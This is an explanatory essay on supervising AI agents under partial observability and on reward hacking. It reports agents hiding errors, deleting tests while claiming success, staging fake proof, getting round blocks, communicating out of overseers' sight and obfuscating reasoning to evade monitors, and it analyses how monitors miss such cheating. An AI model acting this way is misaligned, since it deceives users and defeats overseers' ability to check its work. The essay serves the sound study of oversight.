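The test also needs to be much larger than most of these experiments. When agents succeed about 50% of the time, distinguishing a 5-percentage-point difference between two of them from chance takes roughly 800 test tasks per agent, or fewer if the agents are compared task by task. Each condition also needs several training runs.

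Comparing results across task lengths would be the most informative. If the student stays close to the ceiling on short tasks but falls behind it on long ones while the judge's acceptance rate keeps rising, short experiments have made weak supervision look more effective than it is. The ceiling run would show how much of the decline comes from task length alone.

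## When the supervisor sees only part of what the agent did

A supervisor can accept bad work because it can't recognize a mistake or because it never saw it. The second problem can affect even a very capable supervisor. For example, an expert programmer who reads only an agent's final message won't know that the agent deleted a failing test. The supervisor has partial observability in this case because it sees only part of the trajectory it has to grade.

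An experimenter can separate errors caused by missing information from errors of judgment by having the same judge grade the same attempts twice, once from the agent's report and once from the full record. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of failed attempts when it reads reports and 25% when it reads full records. Missing information then accounts for 35 percentage points. The other 25 points are failures the judge accepts even with the full record, as the judges in the math experiments did. Long records are harder to grade, so this comparison can understate the effect of missing information.

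### What the evaluator believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF does when people judge an agent from a partial view. In their model, the evaluator knows how much every outcome is worth and lacks only information about what happened. The theory uses four quantities:

- The return, G, is the total reward for everything that happened in an attempt.
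- The observation function turns that full history into what the evaluator sees. Different histories can produce the same observation.
- The belief, B, is the probability the evaluator gives to each possible history after seeing the observation.
- The observed return, G_obs, is the average return of those histories, weighted by B.

An evaluator can err in either direction:

overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)

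underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs)

Ordinary RLHF treats evaluators' choices as if the evaluators had seen everything the agent did. With enough data, it therefore learns G_obs instead of G, and the policy that scores highest under G_obs is the one that looks best to the evaluator.

Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both by comparing the trained policy with the truly best one. In deceptive inflation, the average overestimation error and the average observed return are both higher. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive. In overjustification, the average underestimation error is lower, so the evaluator gets a more accurate picture, but the average true return is also lower. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

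They prove that at least one of these must occur if the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. (The proof assumes that the same history always produces the same observation.) For any single attempt, at most one of the two errors is above zero, so:

overestimation error − underestimation error = G_obs − G

The same equation holds for a policy's averages. Compared with the policy that has the highest true return, the trained policy has a higher observed return and a lower true return. This makes the right side of the equation larger, so the left side must be larger too, through more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation together with a higher observed return is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower true return is called overjustification.

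The theorem describes the end point of perfect training on unlimited feedback. It doesn't give the size of the loss or how soon a real training run would reach that point.

### When hiding an error pays

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has installed graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and can try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also use a command that keeps error messages out of the log, and a hidden failure subtracts 1 point more than a reported one.

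The evaluator sees only the log. If it contains nothing about CUDA, the agent either stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. Suppose the installation works half the time, and the evaluator considers these two explanations equally likely. A silent log then looks worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. The average returns are:

| Agent's choice | True return | Observed return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
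| Try CUDA and report errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Reporting errors gives the highest true return, but RLHF trains the agent to hide them. A reported failure has a return of −4, and the evaluator rates a silent log higher than that unless they are more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure.

Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't fully solve the problem. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers. But to an evaluator who is 90% sure that no output means a hidden failure, stopping looks worth −4.4, while trying and reporting errors looks worth −2.5. RLHF then teaches the agent to show that it isn't hiding anything by attempting an installation that will probably fail.

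### When reassurance beats efficient work

In the second example, the agent has installed Python and can add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success adds 5 points, failure subtracts 1, and the two are equally likely. The default log shows only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. With a verbose setting, the log shows that the installation worked, but the evaluator loses 1 point for the extra text.

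The result depends on how likely the evaluator thinks it is that a silent log means success. These are the average returns, not counting the points for Python:

| Agent's choice | True return | Observed, 10% trust | Observed, 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install NumPy quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install NumPy verbosely | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the evaluator is distrustful, RLHF chooses the verbose installation, which is an example of overjustification. If the evaluator is trusting, the agent does nothing and gets credit for work it never did. Quiet installation is the best option, but RLHF won't choose it at any level of trust, because doing nothing produces the same silent log without the risk of a visible failure.

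Lang and colleagues trained policies in both toy environments with simulated evaluators. The policies switched behavior where the theory predicted, except in four NumPy settings.

### Correcting for the evaluator's view

A developer who knows the evaluator's beliefs can sometimes work backward to the true rewards. With 10% trust, the evaluator treats a silent log in the NumPy example as worth 0.5. The developer can learn that stopping is worth 0 from other histories that the evaluator sees in full. The value of a quiet success must then satisfy 0.1 × value = 0.5, which gives the correct answer of 5.

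The CUDA example can't be solved this way. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the feedback determines only the average value of the two cases. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, assigning 10 to both produces the same feedback as assigning 0 to a normal success and 20 to one with errors suppressed. A learner that chose the second pair of values would teach the agent to suppress errors. In general, ambiguity remains if some change to the rewards alters the return of at least one history but leaves the evaluator's expected return unchanged for every observation.

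Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs produced the best policy in three of four tests where ordinary RLHF failed. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because ambiguity remained in that test too.

The harder problem is that nobody knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly. Suppose the developer in the NumPy example assumes 20% trust when the true figure is 10%. The inferred value of a quiet success falls from 5 to 2.5 and quiet installation appears to be worth 0.75, so the agent goes back to verbose installation, which is worth 1.5. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors about beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return, but a small error can still change which policy ranks first. In this example, the agent switches to verbose installation if the developer assumes any trust level above 12.5%.

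Beliefs also differ between people, and nobody has a belief about every possible state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modeling what people expect about a few important features instead. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) offers the simpler step of training the reward model only on what the evaluator saw, for cases where the evaluator fully understands it. The model then can't link a person's approval to events the person didn't see. In theory, it might later apply what it learned about visible failures to hidden ones.

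An evaluator's beliefs can also go out of date as the policy changes. Lang and colleagues show that an evaluator who knew exactly how the current policy behaves and reasoned perfectly would estimate its average return correctly. Evaluators who learn about a trick can update their beliefs, but they may then penalize honest work that looks the same.

### People with three minutes to decide

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more convincing to people. One 7B model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had the passage but only three minutes per question. Another 7B model wrote programs, and 10 students had ten minutes to check each one and could run it on their own tests. Neither group knew whether the output came from a model before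 or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model for general chat | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a shift toward harder questions can't explain the increase. The trained reading model invented more persuasive evidence. The trained programming model wrote less readable code that was still wrong but passed the students' own tests.

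The evaluators had access to everything they needed, but the time limit restricted what they could check. The study therefore mixes limited information with limited ability.

It provides causal evidence about these particular models. When the researchers trained with the correct reward, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. But the setup may provide little evidence about ordinary RLHF. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The policy received such a short excerpt that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, so it had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

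Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full passages, a newer language model and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They attribute the original result to the missing text, but the newer model or the added reasoning must have made some difference too. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as it had in their rerun of the original setup. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain in the other two settings, so it is unknown whether people would still find the corrected models' wrong answers more convincing.

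### What coding agents report

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the AI research organization Transluce, used a language-model judge to look for misleading claims of success in about 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences. In one session, an agent removed a test it had failed to convert, acknowledged this in its reasoning, and then told the user that the tests had been converted.

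The rate of around 2% applies only to the public sessions, which come from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection from open GitHub projects. Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own, or about 1% overall. Weakening monitoring or review without permission appeared in 1.9% of the public sessions and 0.0% of Transluce's. Users in *SWE-chat* often notice problems, as 45.7% of the analyzed Claude Code prompts contained a correction, a rejection or a report of failure. That figure doesn't include problems the users missed.

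Misleading reports were much more common in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tosato, 2026), which asked 12 models to review sets of files. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap, so about 55% of all runs were misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read everything. The tasks were designed to measure this problem, so the rate isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

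Neither study compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so Zhang's and Tosato's rates don't show that training caused the behavior. An agent might oversell its work because training rewarded overselling, or because it lost track of what it had done.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. Using the same approach as Højmark and colleagues, it compares versions of a model from early and late in reinforcement learning. Researchers taught each version either that its grader rewarded finishing the task while its leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The early version broke an explicit promise 40% of the time when it was taught that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it was taught that the grader rewarded honesty. The gap was much larger for the late version, which broke its promise only 9% of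 the time in the honesty-rewarding case. A test of whether the models would fabricate reports showed a similar pattern. More training therefore made the model's honesty depend more on what it thought the grader rewarded, which would be a particular problem if the grader couldn't see the dishonesty.

### What to show the supervisor

A full log of the agent's actions can give the supervisor the missing information, but the supervisor may not be able to evaluate it well. Kenton and colleagues point out that a single attempt by an agent can run to millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read one million. A language model can read faster, but extra material can make it less accurate, as Wan and colleagues found when they gave a judge more screenshots. The agent must also be unable to edit the log, since the agent in the CUDA example controlled which errors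 were recorded.

Summaries are shorter, but if the agent writes them, it chooses what the supervisor sees. Lang and colleagues exclude this case from their theory by assuming that observations depend only on the state of the environment. According to Pipeline Mag's *The Coding Agent's Self-Report Covers One Action in Eleven* (2026), an AI-generated article about a study of 5,851 coding sessions, the agents' closing summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. The study described the summaries as thin rather than false, but a reader of a thin summary still has to rely heavily on their own beliefs about what the agent did.

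Asking the agent for proof has the same weakness. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking a coding agent to demonstrate that it had found the change that caused a bug. The agent produced a convincing video of the program working before the change and failing after it. Luu then tried to reproduce this by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to stage the failure.

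A grader with its own tools, like the judge in *VeriCUA*, can collect evidence itself. It can rerun tests or open the files that the agent says it changed, without reading millions of tokens of the agent's transcript. This works best for facts that are still visible when the agent finishes. If an agent copied private data and then deleted the copy, a check of the final state might find nothing.

Another option is to train a monitor to search the full trajectory for deception. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, reward a monitor for exposing deception and penalize it for false accusations and missed cases. A fixed verifier checks each claim, and the agent loses reward when the verifier confirms it:

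agent's reward = observed reward − λ × verifier's score

The verifier should give 1 for a correct accusation, 0 for correctly reporting no problem and −1 for any mistake, so right and wrong claims about the same trajectory differ by at least 1 point. If the verifier's average score is always off by less than half a point, right claims still score higher on average. Li and colleagues prove that the best strategies are then honest, provided the penalty outweighs what the agent gains by deceiving.

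With agents of up to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0% more than the best alternative, and the gains persisted when the monitor was notably weaker than the agent. However, the monitor's job is easier than grading the whole task, because it only has to find one false claim and point to the evidence. The agents also received a reward for the observed outcome.

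A developer can also have someone examine a random sample of attempts in full, but the smaller the sample, the larger the penalty for hiding errors must be. In the first CUDA example, half of the attempts contain an error that the agent could hide, and hiding errors earns an average of 1 point more per attempt than reporting them. If reviewers catch every hidden error, a penalty of just over 2 points makes hiding unprofitable. If they examine only 5% of attempts, the penalty has to exceed 40 points, so even occasional false accusations would take many points from an honest agent.

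Some consequences of an agent's work appear only after the supervisor has judged it. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem from partial observability, because people can mispredict how an agent's advice will turn out even when nothing is hidden from them. It simulates the outcome during training and collects feedback after people have seen it. The equivalent for an agent's code would be to simulate the program's use well enough to reveal a failure.

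## Reward hacking in frontier coding agents as evidence

Coding agents built on the most capable models cheat on some tasks, and some researchers take this as a sign that supervision is already falling behind. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) argues that cheating becomes more common as agents begin to be more capable than the verifiers that check their work.

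The argument needs three premises:

1. Agents gain reward by exploiting flaws instead of doing the task.
2. The exploits get past supervision.
3. The problem gets worse as agents become more capable.

There are also less worrying explanations. Developers may have built careless test environments that they can repair, overseers may recognize the cheating as soon as they look, and better training may remove it.

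### Four measurements

In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts:

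| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The way an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator leaves those four tasks out. None of these reliably measures the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the four honestly. METR also has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR considers none of its three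 estimates robust.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests, where a model must hack into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. A language model read the full record of each run and flagged cheating attempts by every model tested. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. With that many runs, a rate near 12% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance.

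In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave eight models three attempts at each of 20 programming problems that don't appear in public benchmarks. Gui removed the answers from the environment and counted it as cheating if a model searched for the existing fix instead of working it out. Nearly every model did so, and at least one such search occurred on 18 of the 20 problems. The other two were among the easiest by Gui's measure. A ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, did nothing that Gui counted as cheating.

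Gui concludes that difficulty triggers cheating, though harder problems probably also lead to longer runs, which give a model more chances to search. Gui's definition of cheating is also stricter than the others. The instructions Gui describes don't forbid looking for an existing fix, and a programmer with the same assignment might well check for one.

The fourth measurement supplies the best evidence that cheating can be rare. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. For example, one agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a file that another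 team was still using. These are some of the results:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the ranking of the best models is uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between the best and worst models.

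Cheating rates depend on the test environment and the definition of cheating, so rates from different tests aren't comparable, even for one model. Claude Opus 4.8 had no recorded cheating in Gui's environment. But Rogero cites an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor, in which a model reviewed 731 of Opus 4.8's runs on a public benchmark and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. Gui notes that scores dropped substantially when Cursor blocked access to the web and the projects' later history.

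### From cheating on tests to exploiting a reward

A score on an evaluation doesn't train the model, so these rates support the first premise only if agents learned to cheat by earning reward for it. Gui believes they did, in training environments that leaked the answers. This is plausible because developers often build such environments from public projects and can easily leave later fixes in them by accident. But Gui didn't compare models before and after training, and a model could also have learned from human programmers to look for an existing fix.

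Experiments on training give better evidence. Rogero reports that in Højmark and colleagues' tests of reward-seeking, OpenAI's o3 increasingly favored its grader as training progressed. Olmo 3 didn't show this effect, so the effect may depend on how a developer trains the model.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study at Anthropic, examined the wider effects of learning to exploit a reward. According to Rogero, models that learned to hack rewards became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. RLHF then removed the misbehavior from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

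Inoculation prompting, or telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, was a more successful remedy. A model that hacks the reward is then following instructions, so training doesn't reinforce disobedience along with the hack. Rogero adds that nobody understands well why this works and that later research has found gaps in the method.

The first premise is therefore well supported, but it is weak evidence about the relative ability of agent and supervisor. If a fixed set of tests has a loophole, it will reward an agent for exploiting that loophole, however capable the person who wrote the tests.

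### Repairing the environment

If careless environments cause most cheating, repairing them should end it. The Cursor result shows that repairs can stop much of the cheating from succeeding. Gui also cites an audit that found exploitable flaws in nearly all the agent benchmarks it examined, so there is a lot to repair.

However, repairs don't necessarily stop agents from trying. The models in Gui's experiment kept searching even though there was nothing to find. Rogero reports that when the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, agents tried to get around the block with other commands. In one of AISI's tests, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

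A failed attempt at cheating earns no reward, so it matters less for supervision than a successful one. But developers can fix only the flaws they know about. AISI considers successful cheating especially dangerous in fields such as AI safety research, where it is hard to check whether a task was done properly.

Changing the instructions is an even simpler fix, but the results are mixed. In tests from 2025 that Rogero reproduces, METR measured reward hacking in 80% of attempts with the original prompt. The rate was still 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat" and rose to 95% when it asked for methods the task's designer had likely intended. Later audits that Gui cites found that naming the forbidden sources of answers reduced cheating.

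### Cheating that nobody caught

The second premise is harder to test, because published cheating rates include only the cases that somebody caught. METR's automated scoring counted GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits as successes, and an evaluator who trusted it would have reported a time horizon of over 270 hours. But METR's own review identified the cheating, so the exploits did not get past the supervisor.

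What a monitor reports depends on two things:

reported rate = true cheating rate × share of cases caught

Suppose agents cheat in 15% of runs and a monitor catches 80% of the cases. It then detects cheating in 12% of runs and misses it in 3%. If a later model cheats just as often but the monitor catches only 20% of the cases, the reported rate falls to 3% and the undetected rate rises to 12%. The reported rate would also be 3% if the later model cheated in only 3.75% of runs and the monitor still caught 80% of the cases.

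A low rate of detected cheating on a test is therefore only as reassuring as the evidence about what the monitor misses. AISI estimated this by checking its monitor against cheating that people had found by hand, and it still treats its results as lower bounds. People and monitors may overlook the same things, which limits this check. Suppose a monitor finds 50 cases, and people independently reading the same runs find 40, including 32 that the monitor found. The monitor seems to catch 80% of cases, which implies a total of about 62. Together they found 58, so only about four seem to be missing. But these numbers would be the same if there were 30 more cases that neither could recognize.

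METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR writes that it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less visibly, since they may have learned to evade detection. This reasoning is sound, but it could make any result look worrying. A drop in detected cheating could mean that the model cheats less or that the monitor catches a smaller share of the cheating, so somebody has to measure that share. METR says that a traditional evaluation before release can't settle this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

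A failure at OpenAI comes closest to showing that exploits get past supervision at a frontier developer. According to Rogero, models in training exploited an internal software system for over two months. They first used it to exchange messages and later had administrator access. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. The company revoked the access, fixed the flaws and continued training, but days later the models found another way to communicate. They then attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests.

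The exploitation was already under way when METR published its evaluation on June 26 and cited OpenAI's extensive monitoring as a good sign, although METR was referring to models in internal use, not models in training. The exploitation is weak evidence that the supervisors couldn't recognize cheating. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's scorer. A reviewer doesn't need to be as capable as the agents to see that such messages are a problem, so it is more likely that nobody was reading them.

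Asking an agent whether it cheated is less reliable than inspecting what it did. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Coding agents also give misleading reports of success in real sessions. Reading a model's written reasoning helps only if the model mentions the cheating there, and in AISI's runs it often didn't.

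Using a model's reasoning to train away cheating can make that reasoning less informative. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. As Rogero describes it, penalizing a model for what a monitor sees in its reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions while it keeps hacking. Training against a weak judge has the same problem, except that there the policy learns to fool the grader instead of the monitor. For this reason, METR praises OpenAI for not training against the model's reasoning.

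Even when an overseer catches a cheat, other agents may copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled as rejected, but when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. That is about the same as the 33% who cheated in the first round with an empty record, so it may not reflect copying. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

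Vaid's results show that detecting cheating isn't enough when agents share their work. They aren't evidence that overseers fail to detect it. A developer could try removing rejected work from the shared record.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

The evidence for the third premise is mixed. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that training methods, including alignment training, have a large influence. Rogero lists studies with conflicting results. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, with OpenAI's models as an exception. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which gives models tasks whose instructions conflict with their tests, found the same pattern, with Anthropic's models as the exception. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, found less cheating among more capable models.

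Gray Swan's results also suggest that cheating doesn't simply rise with capability, since some of the most capable models had the lowest rates. Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, which suggests that a developer can reduce cheating while improving a model.

But a benchmark with fixed tasks can show less cheating just because the tasks have become easier for the model. If models cheat mostly when they are stuck, then:

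cheating rate = share of tasks on which the model gets stuck × share of those on which it cheats

An older model that gets stuck on 60% of tasks and cheats on half of those would have a cheating rate of 30%. A newer model that cheats just as often when stuck, but gets stuck on only 10% of tasks, would have a rate of 5%. Its rate would rise to 30% on harder tasks that stop it 60% of the time. Gui's finding that cheating was concentrated on hard problems is consistent with this explanation. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) also supports it, reporting that models which don't cheat on standard tasks may start again on harder versions. A fairer comparison would give each model tasks that it solves honestly about half the time.

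Low rates of cheating in a test may also not carry over to ordinary work if a model recognizes that it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment. But recognizing a test doesn't always prevent cheating. One model in Gui's study correctly guessed that it was working on a benchmark and used this guess to decide where to look for the answer.

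The argument about supervision requires overseers to miss a larger share of the cheating as agents become more capable, whether or not cheating becomes more frequent. Rogero makes a good case that exploits have become more elaborate, but relies mostly on incidents that became known. Controlled experiments with judges have measured missed errors directly, but none of the four frontier measurements varied the supervisor while keeping the agent's attempts the same.

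### A faulty test or a supervisor too weak to notice?

Much of the cheating on programming tests consists of finding the correct answer rather than working it out. The US standards agency NIST calls this solution contamination, meaning that the agent solves a task with information beyond what the designers intended and what the realistic setting would provide. The resulting program may be entirely correct, so even a supervisor who could judge any program perfectly would accept it if they saw only the program. Since the supervisor hasn't missed an error, such cases show instead that the test rewards something other than solving the problem.

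A supervisor is too weak when it sees everything the agent did, knows the rules and still accepts work that breaks them or doesn't do the task. An experimenter can find out how common this is:

1. Collect attempts that the automated test accepted. Identify the illegitimate ones with evidence that the agent can't alter, such as hidden tests and an outside log of the files it opened.
2. Give the supervisor the full record of each attempt and the written rules, with enough time to read them.
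3. Give the same records to a more capable reviewer.

Suppose the first step finds 100 illegitimate attempts. The supervisor recognizes 70 from the full record, the more capable reviewer recognizes another 20, and the last 10 are found only through the hidden tests and the log. The 70 got through because the test was inadequate or nobody looked, so a better test or routine review would catch them. The 20 are evidence that the supervisor was too weak to notice them. Repeating this with increasingly capable agents, on tasks equally hard for each of them, would test the third premise directly.

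The attempts also need to include legitimate ones. A supervisor that rejected everything would catch all 100 cheats, and would be useless.

No reviewer exists that is more capable than agents built on the best available models. An experimenter can still run the comparison on last year's agent, with a weaker model as its supervisor and the best current model as the second reviewer. The count would still leave out any cheating that neither the logs nor the best current model can reveal.
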